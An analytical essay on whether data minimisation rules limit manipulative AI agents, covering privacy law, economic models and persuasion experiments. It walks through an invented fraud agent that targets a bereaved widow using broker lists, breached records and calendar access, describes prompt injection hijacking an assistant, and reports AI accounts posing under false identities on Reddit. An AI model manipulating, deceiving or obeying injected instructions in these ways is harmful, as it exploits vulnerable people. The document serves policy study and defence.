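# Data minimisation as a limit on manipulative AI agents

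## Data minimisation and how a manipulative agent uses personal data

Data minimisation is the rule that an organisation may collect, keep and use personal data only as far as a stated purpose requires. *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025) traces the rule to the US Privacy Act of 1974 and to the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of guidelines from the same period. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent is manipulative if it influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, whether or not its operator wants it to.

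An agent that knows someone's age, debts, habits and recent losses has more information it can use to manipulate them than an agent that knows only their email address. Limiting its access to such facts might therefore reduce how much it can manipulate people. This could be done through rules on data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with), controls against data breaches, and limits on what an agent may read or remember. Whether these measures work depends on which data they remove, who runs the agent, and what else the agent can find.

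### Manipulation and rational persuasion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rationally persuasive AI output from manipulative output. Both can change what a person believes, prefers or does. Rationally persuasive output supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is one form of manipulation, but an agent can also manipulate with true statements alone, for instance by reminding a widow of her loss just before asking her for a decision.

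Unlike the 2019 definition the paper quotes from Susser and colleagues, which describes manipulation as intentional and covert influence, El-Sayed and colleagues' definition does not require intent. It depends only on what the output is likely to do and by what means. A sales agent that has learned by trial and error to press lonely customers harder would fit this definition, even if nobody at the company had noticed.

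The same researchers concede that the line is hard to apply in practice, since a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session. Personalisation, the fitting of a message to facts known or inferred about its recipient, can be used on either side of it. A rule that withholds a kidney disease diagnosis therefore stops a fraudster's agent from using it to invent a transplant fund, but also stops an assistant from using it to suggest a suitable diet.

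### What the rule requires

The best-known version is in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Under neighbouring clauses, organisations must specify legitimate purposes and may not reuse the data in ways that conflict with them. They may keep data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require, and they must secure it against theft and loss. Francis stresses that any processing also needs one of six lawful bases, such as valid consent or the performance of a contract. Minimisation under GDPR is therefore a second test, applied after the organisation has shown that it may handle the data at all.

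European governments are revising the regulation and agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and that negotiations between the EU institutions are still to come.

The United States has no federal equivalent, and Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts saw little prospect of one this year. States are passing their own laws instead. In June 2026, Vermont became the twenty-third state with a comprehensive privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

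Most of these state laws borrow GDPR's wording without its effect. Francis classes fourteen of the nineteen passed by 2024 as procedural data minimisation, which lets a company collect what is reasonably necessary for its purposes "as disclosed to the consumer". These laws don't list lawful bases for processing, so a purpose generally becomes permissible once the privacy notice mentions it. Privacy advocates object that hardly anyone reads the notices. Defenders answer that naming purposes in advance deters speculative hoarding, and that these laws also require opt-in consent for sensitive data. The advocates' case seems stronger for manipulation, because "personalised offers and recommendations" is an easy purpose to disclose and would cover much of the data a manipulative sales agent needs.

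The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) goes further, allowing a company to collect ordinary personal data only where this is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a product or service that the consumer has requested. A company may collect, use or share sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary". Sensitive data includes health, religion, ethnic origin, immigration status and precise location, and the law bans its sale outright. Consent does not lift the limit, as Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* points out, so a company cannot comply by rewriting its notice.

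For ordinary data, however, Maryland's necessity test applies only to collection. Francis notes that once a company has validly collected an address or a purchase history, it may use it for any purpose it has adequately disclosed. The law took effect in October 2025, and some of its duties do not apply to processing before 1 April 2026, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), so researchers have had little time to observe their effect.

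Other states' laws fall between the two models. California ties collection and use partly to what consumers would reasonably expect. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required collection to be proportionate as well as necessary, but it still judges both against the disclosed purpose. Bans on selling particular kinds of data have spread faster than Maryland's necessity test. Morgan Lewis' *US State Consumer Privacy Law Update* (2026) lists four states that prohibit the sale of precise location data (Connecticut, Maryland, Oregon and Virginia), and New Jersey banned the sale of sensitive data in June.

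None of these rules caps the amount of data. *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, describes processing as necessary if the organisation cannot reach its objective by less intrusive means. This test can allow a vast dataset or rule out a single fact. The French data protection authority applied it when it refused a pharmaceutical company's request for the records of every active patient at the medical centres in a prostate cancer research project. Most of those patients did not have the disease.

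What counts as minimal data depends on the purpose for collecting it. If a company's purpose is to raise sales, knowing when a customer is vulnerable can seem useful and perhaps even necessary. GDPR addresses this problem by requiring the purpose to be legitimate, while the procedural state laws address it less fully. Agents add another difficulty because they often decide for themselves what data a task needs. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a business asks an agent for a sales forecast, and the agent decides that it needs two years of past figures and retrieves them. Minimisation assumes that someone specifies the data beforehand, which nobody did in this case.

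### Five decisions and five sources

Carol Dembski, an invented example, is 63, keeps the accounts of an elementary school near Baltimore, has kidney disease, and lost her husband in the spring. An agent trying to get her money has to choose her as a target, then decide when to approach her, what pretext and wording to use, and how to continue once she answers. Personal data can help with each of these decisions.

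A broker sells a list of homeowners over sixty whose spouse has died within the past year, and the agent finds Carol on it. Choosing targets this way saves effort, which matters less as AI makes messages easier to write, but it also helps the agent avoid people who would spot the fraud and report it.

Berrick observes that AI assistants may be most valuable where the data are most sensitive, in managing a person's email, calendar or investments, and that some take screenshots of the browser window, from which an observer could infer intimate details. Carol's tool permissions, the settings that decide which files, accounts and services an agent may use, let her assistant read her calendar, which shows a meeting with the estate lawyer on Thursday. A manipulative agent could use that entry to time a message about a missing document for Wednesday evening, when it would be most effective.

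A data breach can give a manipulative agent a pretext. Thieves once copied the customer file of a mail-order pharmacy, which included Carol's phone number, the last digits of a bank card and the name of a drug. Someone who can recite her last order has a reason to contact her, and she would see that knowledge as close to proof of identity.

The wording draws on whatever anyone can find about a person online. An obituary names her husband, son and parish. The school's staff page gives her job title. A few posts in a gardening group show how she writes and what makes her laugh.

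In her reply, she mentions that her son normally deals with these things and that she is embarrassed about being late with the property tax. The agent now has two facts that no broker sold it, and it can steer her away from her son and use her embarrassment about the tax to pressure her. El-Sayed and colleagues count this among the reasons generative AI presents a new kind of risk, because a system can adjust its manipulation in real time as the person responds, and over a long conversation it can manipulate them in steps too small to notice.

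The example pairs decisions with sources for convenience. The agent could have picked Carol out from the obituary just as well as from the broker's list, and it would have found a better pretext in her inbox than in the pharmacy's old file.

### What each restriction reaches

| Source of data | Rules on data brokers | Breach controls | Limits on agent access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought from brokers | Reach it at collection and at sale | Only against theft from the broker | No, unless the agent's operator blocks purchases |
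| Leaked in breaches | Indirectly: a broker that holds less can leak less | Reach it before the theft, not after | No |
| Granted through tool permissions | No | Protect the accounts against outsiders, not against the agent | Reach it directly |
| Found in public traces | Mostly no | No | Only where the operator blocks web search |
| Learned in conversation | No, unless someone sells the transcript | Stored transcripts only | Stored memory, not the exchange under way |

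Rules on brokers would stop the sale of some facts about Carol but not others. Maryland's law bars the companies it covers from selling the location trail that leads from her house to a dialysis centre. Her age, house and widowhood are not on any list of sensitive data. A broker may still have trouble collecting them from private sources, because Carol never requested anything from it, but a shop that collected her details to deliver a parcel may sell them if its notice covers the sale and she has not opted out. The protection for health data also has a loophole, because Maryland's definition covers data that a company "uses to identify" someone's health status. A record of low-potassium groceries is therefore ordinary data until somebody uses it to infer an illness. Language models readily perform profile inference, which means deducing facts that a person never stated.

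Breach controls only work if they are in place before the data is stolen, because no regulator can recall a file once it is circulating. Encryption and access rules might have stopped the theft from the pharmacy. There would also have been less to steal if the pharmacy had erased old orders once it no longer needed them, as GDPR's storage rule requires. Some of the stolen data, such as card numbers, goes out of date, but a date of birth stays accurate.

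Public information is the largest gap in data minimisation as a limit on manipulative agents. Article 5 of the GDPR makes no exception for it, but Maryland excludes it from the definition of personal data. Maryland's exclusion covers government records, information a company reasonably believes the consumer or the media lawfully made public, and even information the company hears from someone the consumer told, unless the consumer had restricted it to a specific audience. Vermont's new privacy law, which takes effect in 2028, still protects facts that a website has compiled into a public profile of a person. However, the state's revised data broker law, in force from January 2027, widens the exclusion for public information, which used to cover only facts about a person's business or profession.

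An operator can limit an agent's memory so that it can't use Carol's remark about the property tax in next month's chat, but the agent can still use the remark in its next sentence.

### Who runs the agent

The same restriction binds a criminal, a company and a hijacked assistant very differently.

A criminal who runs their own agent ignores their legal duties as a data user, so restrictions work only through others, such as a pharmacy that protects its records or a broker that refuses to sell. Vermont's revised law requires brokers to verify a buyer's identity, review the buyer's stated purpose, and refuse the sale if they have reasonable grounds to expect unlawful use. (The legislature left out a central deletion mechanism like the one in California's Delete Act and asked for a feasibility study.) A competent fraudster will lie about the purpose, so these checks do more to make data harder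 to buy than to prevent the purchase. Limits on what the agent can access do nothing, because the criminal sets its permissions.

A lawful company whose agent serves its commercial interest has a known address, a privacy notice and something to lose by breaking the law, and all the rules above apply to it if it is large enough. (Maryland's start at 35,000 consumers a year, or at 10,000 for firms that earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data.) But the company has little need to buy data about Carol from a broker, because it can learn about her from what she tells its agent. Maryland lets her opt out of targeted advertising, which it defines as advertising based on her activity across unaffiliated websites and apps. The definition excludes advertising based on what she does within the company's own site or app, as well as answers to her requests for information. The strict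 rule on sensitive data still applies there, though it doesn't cover her loneliness. If a supplements retailer's agent works out that she has kidney disease, the retailer may use that only where the product she asked for strictly requires it.

A third party can turn a user's own assistant against them, usually through prompt injection, which Berrick lists among the security threats to agents. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the assistant treats them as orders. Carol's assistant, which she trusts, could then search her inbox on the attacker's behalf and tell her that the lawyer's invoice is due today. Rules on data brokers wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to buy any data. The risk depends almost entirely on the assistant's tool permissions, since even a fully compromised assistant can't exploit the lawyer's messages if it can't open them.

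### When a restriction matters

A restriction on data reduces manipulation if three conditions hold. The data must make manipulation more likely to succeed, the restriction must actually remove the data, and the agent must have no substitute available.

Simple arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Suppose that a manipulative approach succeeds with probability *p*₁ when the agent has a certain kind of data and *p*₀ when it does not. Let *r* be the share of approaches in which the restriction removes the data, and *s* the share of those in which the agent finds a substitute just as good. The success rate then falls by

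(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *r* × (1 − *s*).

With invented figures of 10% and 6% for the two probabilities, and one half each for *r* and *s*, the fall is one percentage point, from 10% to 9%. Because the terms multiply, the fall is close to zero if any one of them is. A ban that removes every record from the market achieves nothing if the agent can rebuild the profile from an obituary and a staff page, or if a generic message works as well as a personal one.

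Different kinds of evidence inform different terms of the formula. Randomised experiments can estimate the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀. Enforcement records show how much data a rule removes, and benchmarks of agent access show the same for tool permissions. Attempts to rebuild profiles from public traces give some idea of *s*. The formula leaves out the number of people targeted. A criminal who loses the list of widows may write to ten times as many people, which can produce more victims even at a lower success rate.

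## Economic models of when withholding data protects people

Economists have modelled when a seller's knowledge about its customers harms them, and whose data that knowledge comes from. The models don't measure manipulation, so they can't supply numbers for the formula above. But they help explain why a restriction can fail even when it removes all of a person's data, because much of what a platform knows about that person comes from other people's data.

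### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models an online platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price the platform chooses. A product is either good (worth 1 to the user) or bad (worth 0), and the user can learn which only by buying it. Only bad products produce bad news, so the user who receives it knows the product is bad. The news eventually arrives unless the product is "glossy". Glossiness is anything that makes a product look better than it is, such as attractive packaging or a cost that arrives late, and it hides the bad news while it lasts. It ends at random at a rate ρ, so a low ρ means it tends to last a long time.

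Without data on glossiness, the platform knows only what the user knows. It offers the product she thinks most likely to be good, and switches when bad news arrives. With the data, it knows from the start which products are glossy for her. Only bad products are glossy in the model, so the platform also knows that these are bad. The user doesn't realise that the platform knows this, and infers nothing from what it offers.

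Either way, the platform charges exactly what the user believes the product is worth. If both sides know the same things, she breaks even on average. If the platform knows more than she does, she can end up better or worse off.

Suppose a buyer gives every product a 50% chance of being good, half of the bad products are glossy, and glossiness never ends. If the platform offers her a glossy product, she pays 0.50 at first. As time passes without bad news, she becomes more confident and the price climbs towards 0.67, even though the product is worth nothing. A product that the platform knows is not glossy has a two-thirds chance of being good, so it would be a bargain for her at 0.50. The platform still prefers to offer the glossy one because bad news will never interrupt the sales.

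When glossiness fades quickly, the incentive reverses. Bad news about the glossy product would soon reach the user, so the platform steers the user towards something better and both gain. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge harms users if ρ is low enough and helps them if it is high enough. They don't estimate where real products fall. An annuity with a generous first-year bonus and a heavy exit charge in year six is presumably near the harmful end, and a blender that breaks within a week is presumably near the helpful end.

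A wider choice of products also hurts the user if glossiness lasts, the platform already has enough products, and she has no strong view about which are good. In the example above, a quarter of all products are glossy, so a platform with two products has a glossy one to offer 44% of the time, and a platform with ten has one 94% of the time. A shopping agent that can search the whole web can choose from far more than ten.

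These results depend on the user being naive. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer profit from its information. Telling people about the practice might therefore protect them as well as withholding the data would. However, in an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) thought it unclear whether telling people would change their behaviour much.

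The 2024 manuscript of *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* lists data minimisation first among three policies that could help, along with transparency and competition. However, its model doesn't include data minimisation, and its results imply that withholding the data would also remove the platform's help to users when products' glossiness fades quickly.

### What other people's data reveal

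A platform can't easily learn from Carol Dembski which annuity she will overrate, because she has not bought one yet. It has to estimate this from the purchases, page visits and reviews of people like her. It needs only a few facts about Carol herself, such as her age and that she is a widow, to place her in a group.

Economists use the term "data externality" for the effect of one person's disclosure revealing something about another person, who had no say in it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by how much the disclosure reduces the error in a platform's best estimate of the other person's trait.

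In one example, Carol and a colleague each have a trait, such as how readily they give in to a deadline. Both traits are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation *r*. Each disclosure equals the trait plus independent noise with variance 1. Before anyone discloses, the platform's uncertainty about Carol's trait is its full variance, 1.

- The colleague's disclosure has variance 2 and covariance *r* with Carol's trait, so on its own it removes *r*²/2 of the uncertainty about Carol.
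- Carol's own disclosure, on its own, removes 1/2.
- Both disclosures together remove 2/(4 − *r*²).

At *r* = 0.8, Carol's data and her colleague's data together reduce the uncertainty about Carol by 0.595, and the colleague's data alone reduces it by 0.32. So even if Carol withholds her data, her colleague's data reveals about 54% of what both would reveal together. At *r* = 0.5, the figure is about 23%.

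The externality also gives her less reason to withhold her data. At *r* = 0.8, disclosing would remove 0.5 of the uncertainty if her colleague stayed silent, but only a further 0.275 if the colleague has already disclosed. She has less privacy left to protect, so she will accept a lower price for her data. In the model, both women sell their data even if each values her privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.85, the platform pays less for both women's data than it would have paid for one woman's. On this account, people's willingness to give up data cheaply is poor evidence that they don't care about privacy.

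Even modest correlations matter when more people disclose. If every pair of people has correlation *r*, the general formula in *Too Much Data* implies that *n* disclosures by others remove a fraction *nr*²/(2 − *r* + *nr*) of the uncertainty about Carol. The table gives this reduction as a share of what the platform would learn if she disclosed too.

| Correlation | 1 other person discloses | 10 others disclose | 100 others disclose |
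| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 62% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 91% | 96% |

In this set-up, however, other people's disclosures can remove no more than *r* of the uncertainty about Carol, no matter how many people disclose. At a correlation of 0.2, a million disclosures would still leave 80% of it. The remaining uncertainty is about things specific to Carol, like her Thursday meeting with the estate lawyer, which other people's shopping histories won't reveal.

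Other people's data can also help someone who discloses nothing. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes a case where people's tastes are unrelated but their impressions of a product all contain the same error. Seeing other people's impressions lets a consumer correct her own, but those impressions tell the seller nothing about her taste. Other people's data harm her only when they reveal something about her that the seller can use against her.

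### How much data a system can lose

In the table, the hundredth disclosure adds much less than the first. Recommender systems show a similar pattern. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) used ratings from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films, and hid most of some people's ratings from two algorithms that were standard at the time. One algorithm predicts a person's ratings from those of similar users. When it was given 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, with 79% of the data withheld on average, its score for ranking films fell only from 0.777 to 0.762. With a single rating, the score fell to 0.681. The other algorithm, which summarises each user and film with a few dozen numbers, ranked films about equally well however few ratings it was given.

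But the algorithms still had the complete records of the other 70% of users. The experiment therefore tested what happens when only a minority withholds data, and the losses were small partly because of the data externality. Some individuals also had large losses that the averages don't show.

Later work suggests that less data can be cut. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) compares methods for trimming a user's history while keeping 99% of a recommender's performance. For one common type of recommender, the most effective method had to keep 46% of the data in the longest Netflix histories in the comparison, and 78% in the shortest. Most of the other methods kept over 80%. So a long history contains a lot of unneeded data, but identifying it takes work, and a short history has little to cut.

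Film ratings are also a favourable case for applying the result to manipulation, because one rating is much like another. Personal records vary more in importance. A manipulative agent may find the fact that Carol's husband died in the spring more useful than a thousand of her purchases, so a rule that removed 79% of her records but kept that one might protect her very little.

### Opting out alone and limiting everyone

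The models predict that an individual opt-out protects information specific to one person but does little to protect what she shares with a group. If Carol opts out, a platform loses her appointments and her worries about the property tax. It still has data on how recently widowed homeowners in their sixties respond to annuities, and an obituary is enough to identify her as one of them. Her opt-out also does almost nothing for the other widows, so even a widely used deletion scheme could leave the group patterns intact.

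A limit that covers everyone can restrict what these patterns reveal, but only if it is severe. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred disclosures by others remove 48.5% of the uncertainty about Carol. Fifty would still remove 47.2%, and ten would remove 38.5%. Trimming each person's record works no better. If a rule quadrupled the variance of the noise in every disclosure, Carol's own would remove 20% of the uncertainty instead of 50%, but the hundred others would still remove 45.9%. Milder limits on everyone therefore protect much the same things as an opt-out does. To protect people from inferences about their group, a rule would have to stop nearly all collection of the relevant data or forbid the inference itself.

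Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a technical alternative in *Too Much Data*. A trusted intermediary would collect everyone's data and transform them before passing them on, so that the records of people who share reveal nothing about those who don't. In the model, this always does at least as well as either the unregulated market or shutting the market down. But the intermediary would need data even from people who want to withhold them, which would make it an attractive target for a breach.

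Another option is to give people a right over how companies use other people's data to draw conclusions about them. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies this for prices. In one example, an insurer charges 3 to any customer it thinks has more than a one-in-three chance of valuing the policy that highly, and 1 to everyone else. It puts one customer's chance at 31%, so she pays 1. A retailer then reveals that someone similar to her has expensive tastes. The insurer raises its estimate to 37.5% and her price to 3, though she disclosed nothing. Other customers' prices fall from 3 to 1 in the same way.

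Sun finds that letting each customer veto the use of data to set her own price does at least as well as either a blanket ban or no rule. In an example where one customer loses from this use and another gains, their combined benefit is about 0.35 with no rule, zero with a ban and 0.50 with consent. Argenziano and Bonatti model a consumer whose own record follows her from one firm to the next. They find that consent requirements always help consumers, while limits on discriminatory offers hurt them.

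These results are a serious objection to blanket limits where the issue is price, but they apply poorly to manipulation. Consent works in Sun's model because each customer can tell whether the use of the data benefits her, whereas the harm in the glossiness model arises because she can't. A widow who thinks the annuity suits her would agree to the recommendation and to the use of other widows' data in making it. Manipulation is therefore a stronger reason than pricing for limits that don't depend on consent.

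### Where conversational agents differ

The glossiness model has one platform, and the 2023 version leaves competition to future work. *Too Much Data* includes competing platforms and finds that competition doesn't reliably fix the problem and can make it worse. Neither paper considers a second agent that works for the user. An independent assistant that read the annuity contract and pointed out the exit charge would let the user learn about it years earlier. In the model, learning bad news that much sooner makes the platform's knowledge harmless.

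The simplest version of *Too Much Data* also assumes that everyone knows how people's traits correlate, but the same inefficiency arises when the platform and its users know only how likely each pattern of correlation is. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open the case of a platform that learns the pattern from experience, as an agent could by trying out messages on thousands of people. A language model has probably also learned a good deal from its training text about how bereaved or indebted people behave, and later restrictions on data sharing would not remove that knowledge.

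The most important difference is that an agent can lie. The platform in the glossiness model influences the user only through the products it offers and the prices it sets. It has to find products that are already glossy, and it needs other buyers' data to do so. An agent can falsely tell Carol that the annuity has no exit charge. Personal data may still help the agent choose a lie she will believe, but it doesn't need that data to find something to sell her. The model therefore probably overstates how much data minimisation would achieve against an agent that lies.

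The platform in the model learns which products are glossy before it makes its first offer, but agents also collect data while they are manipulating someone. What Carol says in a conversation is also a disclosure, and the agent learns most from it when it can learn little about her from other people's data. If a hundred others disclose, her disclosure removes a further 0.04 of the uncertainty at a correlation of 0.8, but 0.37 at a correlation of 0.2. An opt-out protects her best when she has little in common with other people, but a few candid remarks to the agent can then undo most of the protection.

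## Experiments on changing opinions with and without personal data

To measure how much personal data adds to an AI system's influence, researchers have to keep the system the same and vary only the data. They randomly assign each participant to talk to a model that has personal data about them or to the same model without it. The difference between the two groups estimates *p*₁ − *p*₀, the success rate with the data minus the rate without it. Some of the best-known trials make a different comparison, which makes personal data look more powerful than the trials show it to be. Nearly all of the trials measure persuasion in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about manipulation.

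### Political conversations

In the largest trial, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. The work appeared in *Science* that December. Each model argued for a set position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They personalised the models in three ways:

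- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on successful past conversations. About half of these came with the rating, the explanation and nine more facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the view and how much the issue mattered to the person.
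- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several draft replies will shift the person's opinion most, and let it see all these facts for half of the participants.

Personalisation increased opinion change by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any study. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so removing the personal data would have reduced the effect by less than a twentieth.

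Other methods changed opinions far more without using personal data. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Using a reward model to choose replies added 2.32 points for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 0.63 points for commercial ones.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Reward-model selection lowered the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 percentage points. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims.

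An operator who lost the personal data but switched from the plain instruction to the factual one would gain about five times as much persuasiveness as they had lost. So a better prompt can make up for lost data, just as another source of data can.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two instructions for fitting a model's argument to the person. One told the model to appeal to the participant's core moral values, and the other told it to draw out the participant's views before arguing. Models given either instruction were less persuasive than models given the plain instruction.

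However, participants could still reveal their position and reasons to the models without personal data, because they typed replies for several turns. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having the data in advance. A model that sends a single message gets no such replies, but even then personal data may not help. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes. On average, these messages worked no better than a well-written generic one.

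The same survey reasonably cautions against reading too much into such results. A model with personal data can do everything a model without it can, and more, so a trial that finds no gain may only show that the model used the data badly. But Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations with known outcomes, about half of them with personal data attached. If age, party or ideology had been very useful for choosing replies, that training had a good chance of revealing this.

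### Why a human opponent is the wrong baseline

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely quoted result that seems to contradict these findings. In the study, 900 people held short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each defending an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent after the debate compared with the odds when the opponent was a human without these facts.

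| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Baseline | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% (not significant) | +81.2% |

The commonly quoted 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of adding data. The bottom row shows the effect of the data alone, with GPT-4's odds 48.7% higher with the data than without it.

Salvi and colleagues first reported this difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04), but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a *P* value of 0.07 and a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation alone. With 150 debates in each group, the trial is too small to distinguish a profile that has no effect from one that doubles the odds, so it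 doesn't conflict with the much more precise estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues.

Comparisons with humans also give inconsistent results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and people. Only one of their twelve comparisons gave the model personal data. The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) favour the models. A gap between a model and a person can reflect speed, command of facts or the skill of the person recruited, none of which a privacy rule changes.

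A trial also can't isolate the effect of personal data if it personalises every text. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 people texts on ten divisive issues. Every model wrote from the reader's profile, and there was no generic version for comparison. The trial does show that a personalised text can fail to persuade, because GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did.

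### The covert trial on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich directly compared AI persuasion with and without personal data, but they tested it on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), one model read the last 100 posts and comments of each person in the personalised condition and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B then drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post itself.

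Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, and ordinary users' replies 2.7%. The models therefore had a large advantage over people, and the profile contributed little to it. The way the models wrote mattered more, since a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had previously won deltas earned one only 9.0% of the time.

The trial was too small to settle whether personalisation had an effect. The researchers discarded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If these were split about equally among the three conditions, the 95% interval for the effect of personalisation is roughly −7 to +9.5 points. The summary also gives no figure for how often the inferred traits were right. The generic condition included the post, where the author had already stated the opinion and the reasons for it, and these are probably more useful for writing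 a rebuttal than the author's age.

People on the forum objected to the secrecy, the profiling without consent and the invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A later analysis of the comments, *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), counts 34 accounts and more than 1,500 comments. The researchers told the moderators about the trial only after it had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the trial "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

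According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its ethics committee's approval but issued the principal investigator a warning. The researchers then dropped the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and their draft paper is no longer online. The figures above therefore come from work that was never published in a journal.

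Data minimisation also doesn't stop an agent from inventing an identity. Even if a rule hides Carol Dembski's bereavement from the agent, it can still claim to be a widow.

### Donations and advertisements

Getting people to give money is closer to a fraudster's goal than getting them to change their rating on a political question. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed participants six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a reader with the opposite profile.

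In the first experiment (658 participants), correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second (642 participants), they raised 13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

This gain is hard to attribute to the model's use of the data. The percentages combine human and model posts, and the model's posts were the same ones that showed no gain in the first experiment. Participants in the second experiment also rated the model's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 against 4.94 out of 7). The human posts came from new writers, who wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves. Still, the benefit of personalisation was not significantly larger for human posts than for model posts, so the model's posts may account for some of the gain.

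Posts personalised for the wrong kind of reader reduced donations in the first experiment. In the second, they raised about as much as generic posts, but participants rated the model's mismatched posts well below its generic ones, at 4.55 out of 7. An agent would therefore do better to send a generic message when its data are doubtful. If it personalises using wrong data, it may do worse than it would with none, so a restriction that leaves a manipulative agent with stale records could protect people more than one that leaves it with nothing. However, the mismatched posts were written for a reader with every trait reversed, and real errors are usually smaller.

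Results in advertising are similarly mixed. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness to new experience and for people high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed. They showed 400 participants one advertisement each and measured their personalities afterwards. Participants high in openness rated the product in the openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, while others rated it 3.71. Participants high in neuroticism rated the product in the neuroticism advertisement slightly lower than others did, but the difference was not significant.

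The experiment compared different kinds of people looking at the same text, and people who are open to new experiences may simply like advertisements for new phones. It included no generic advertisement, so it did not test a model with personal data against one without.

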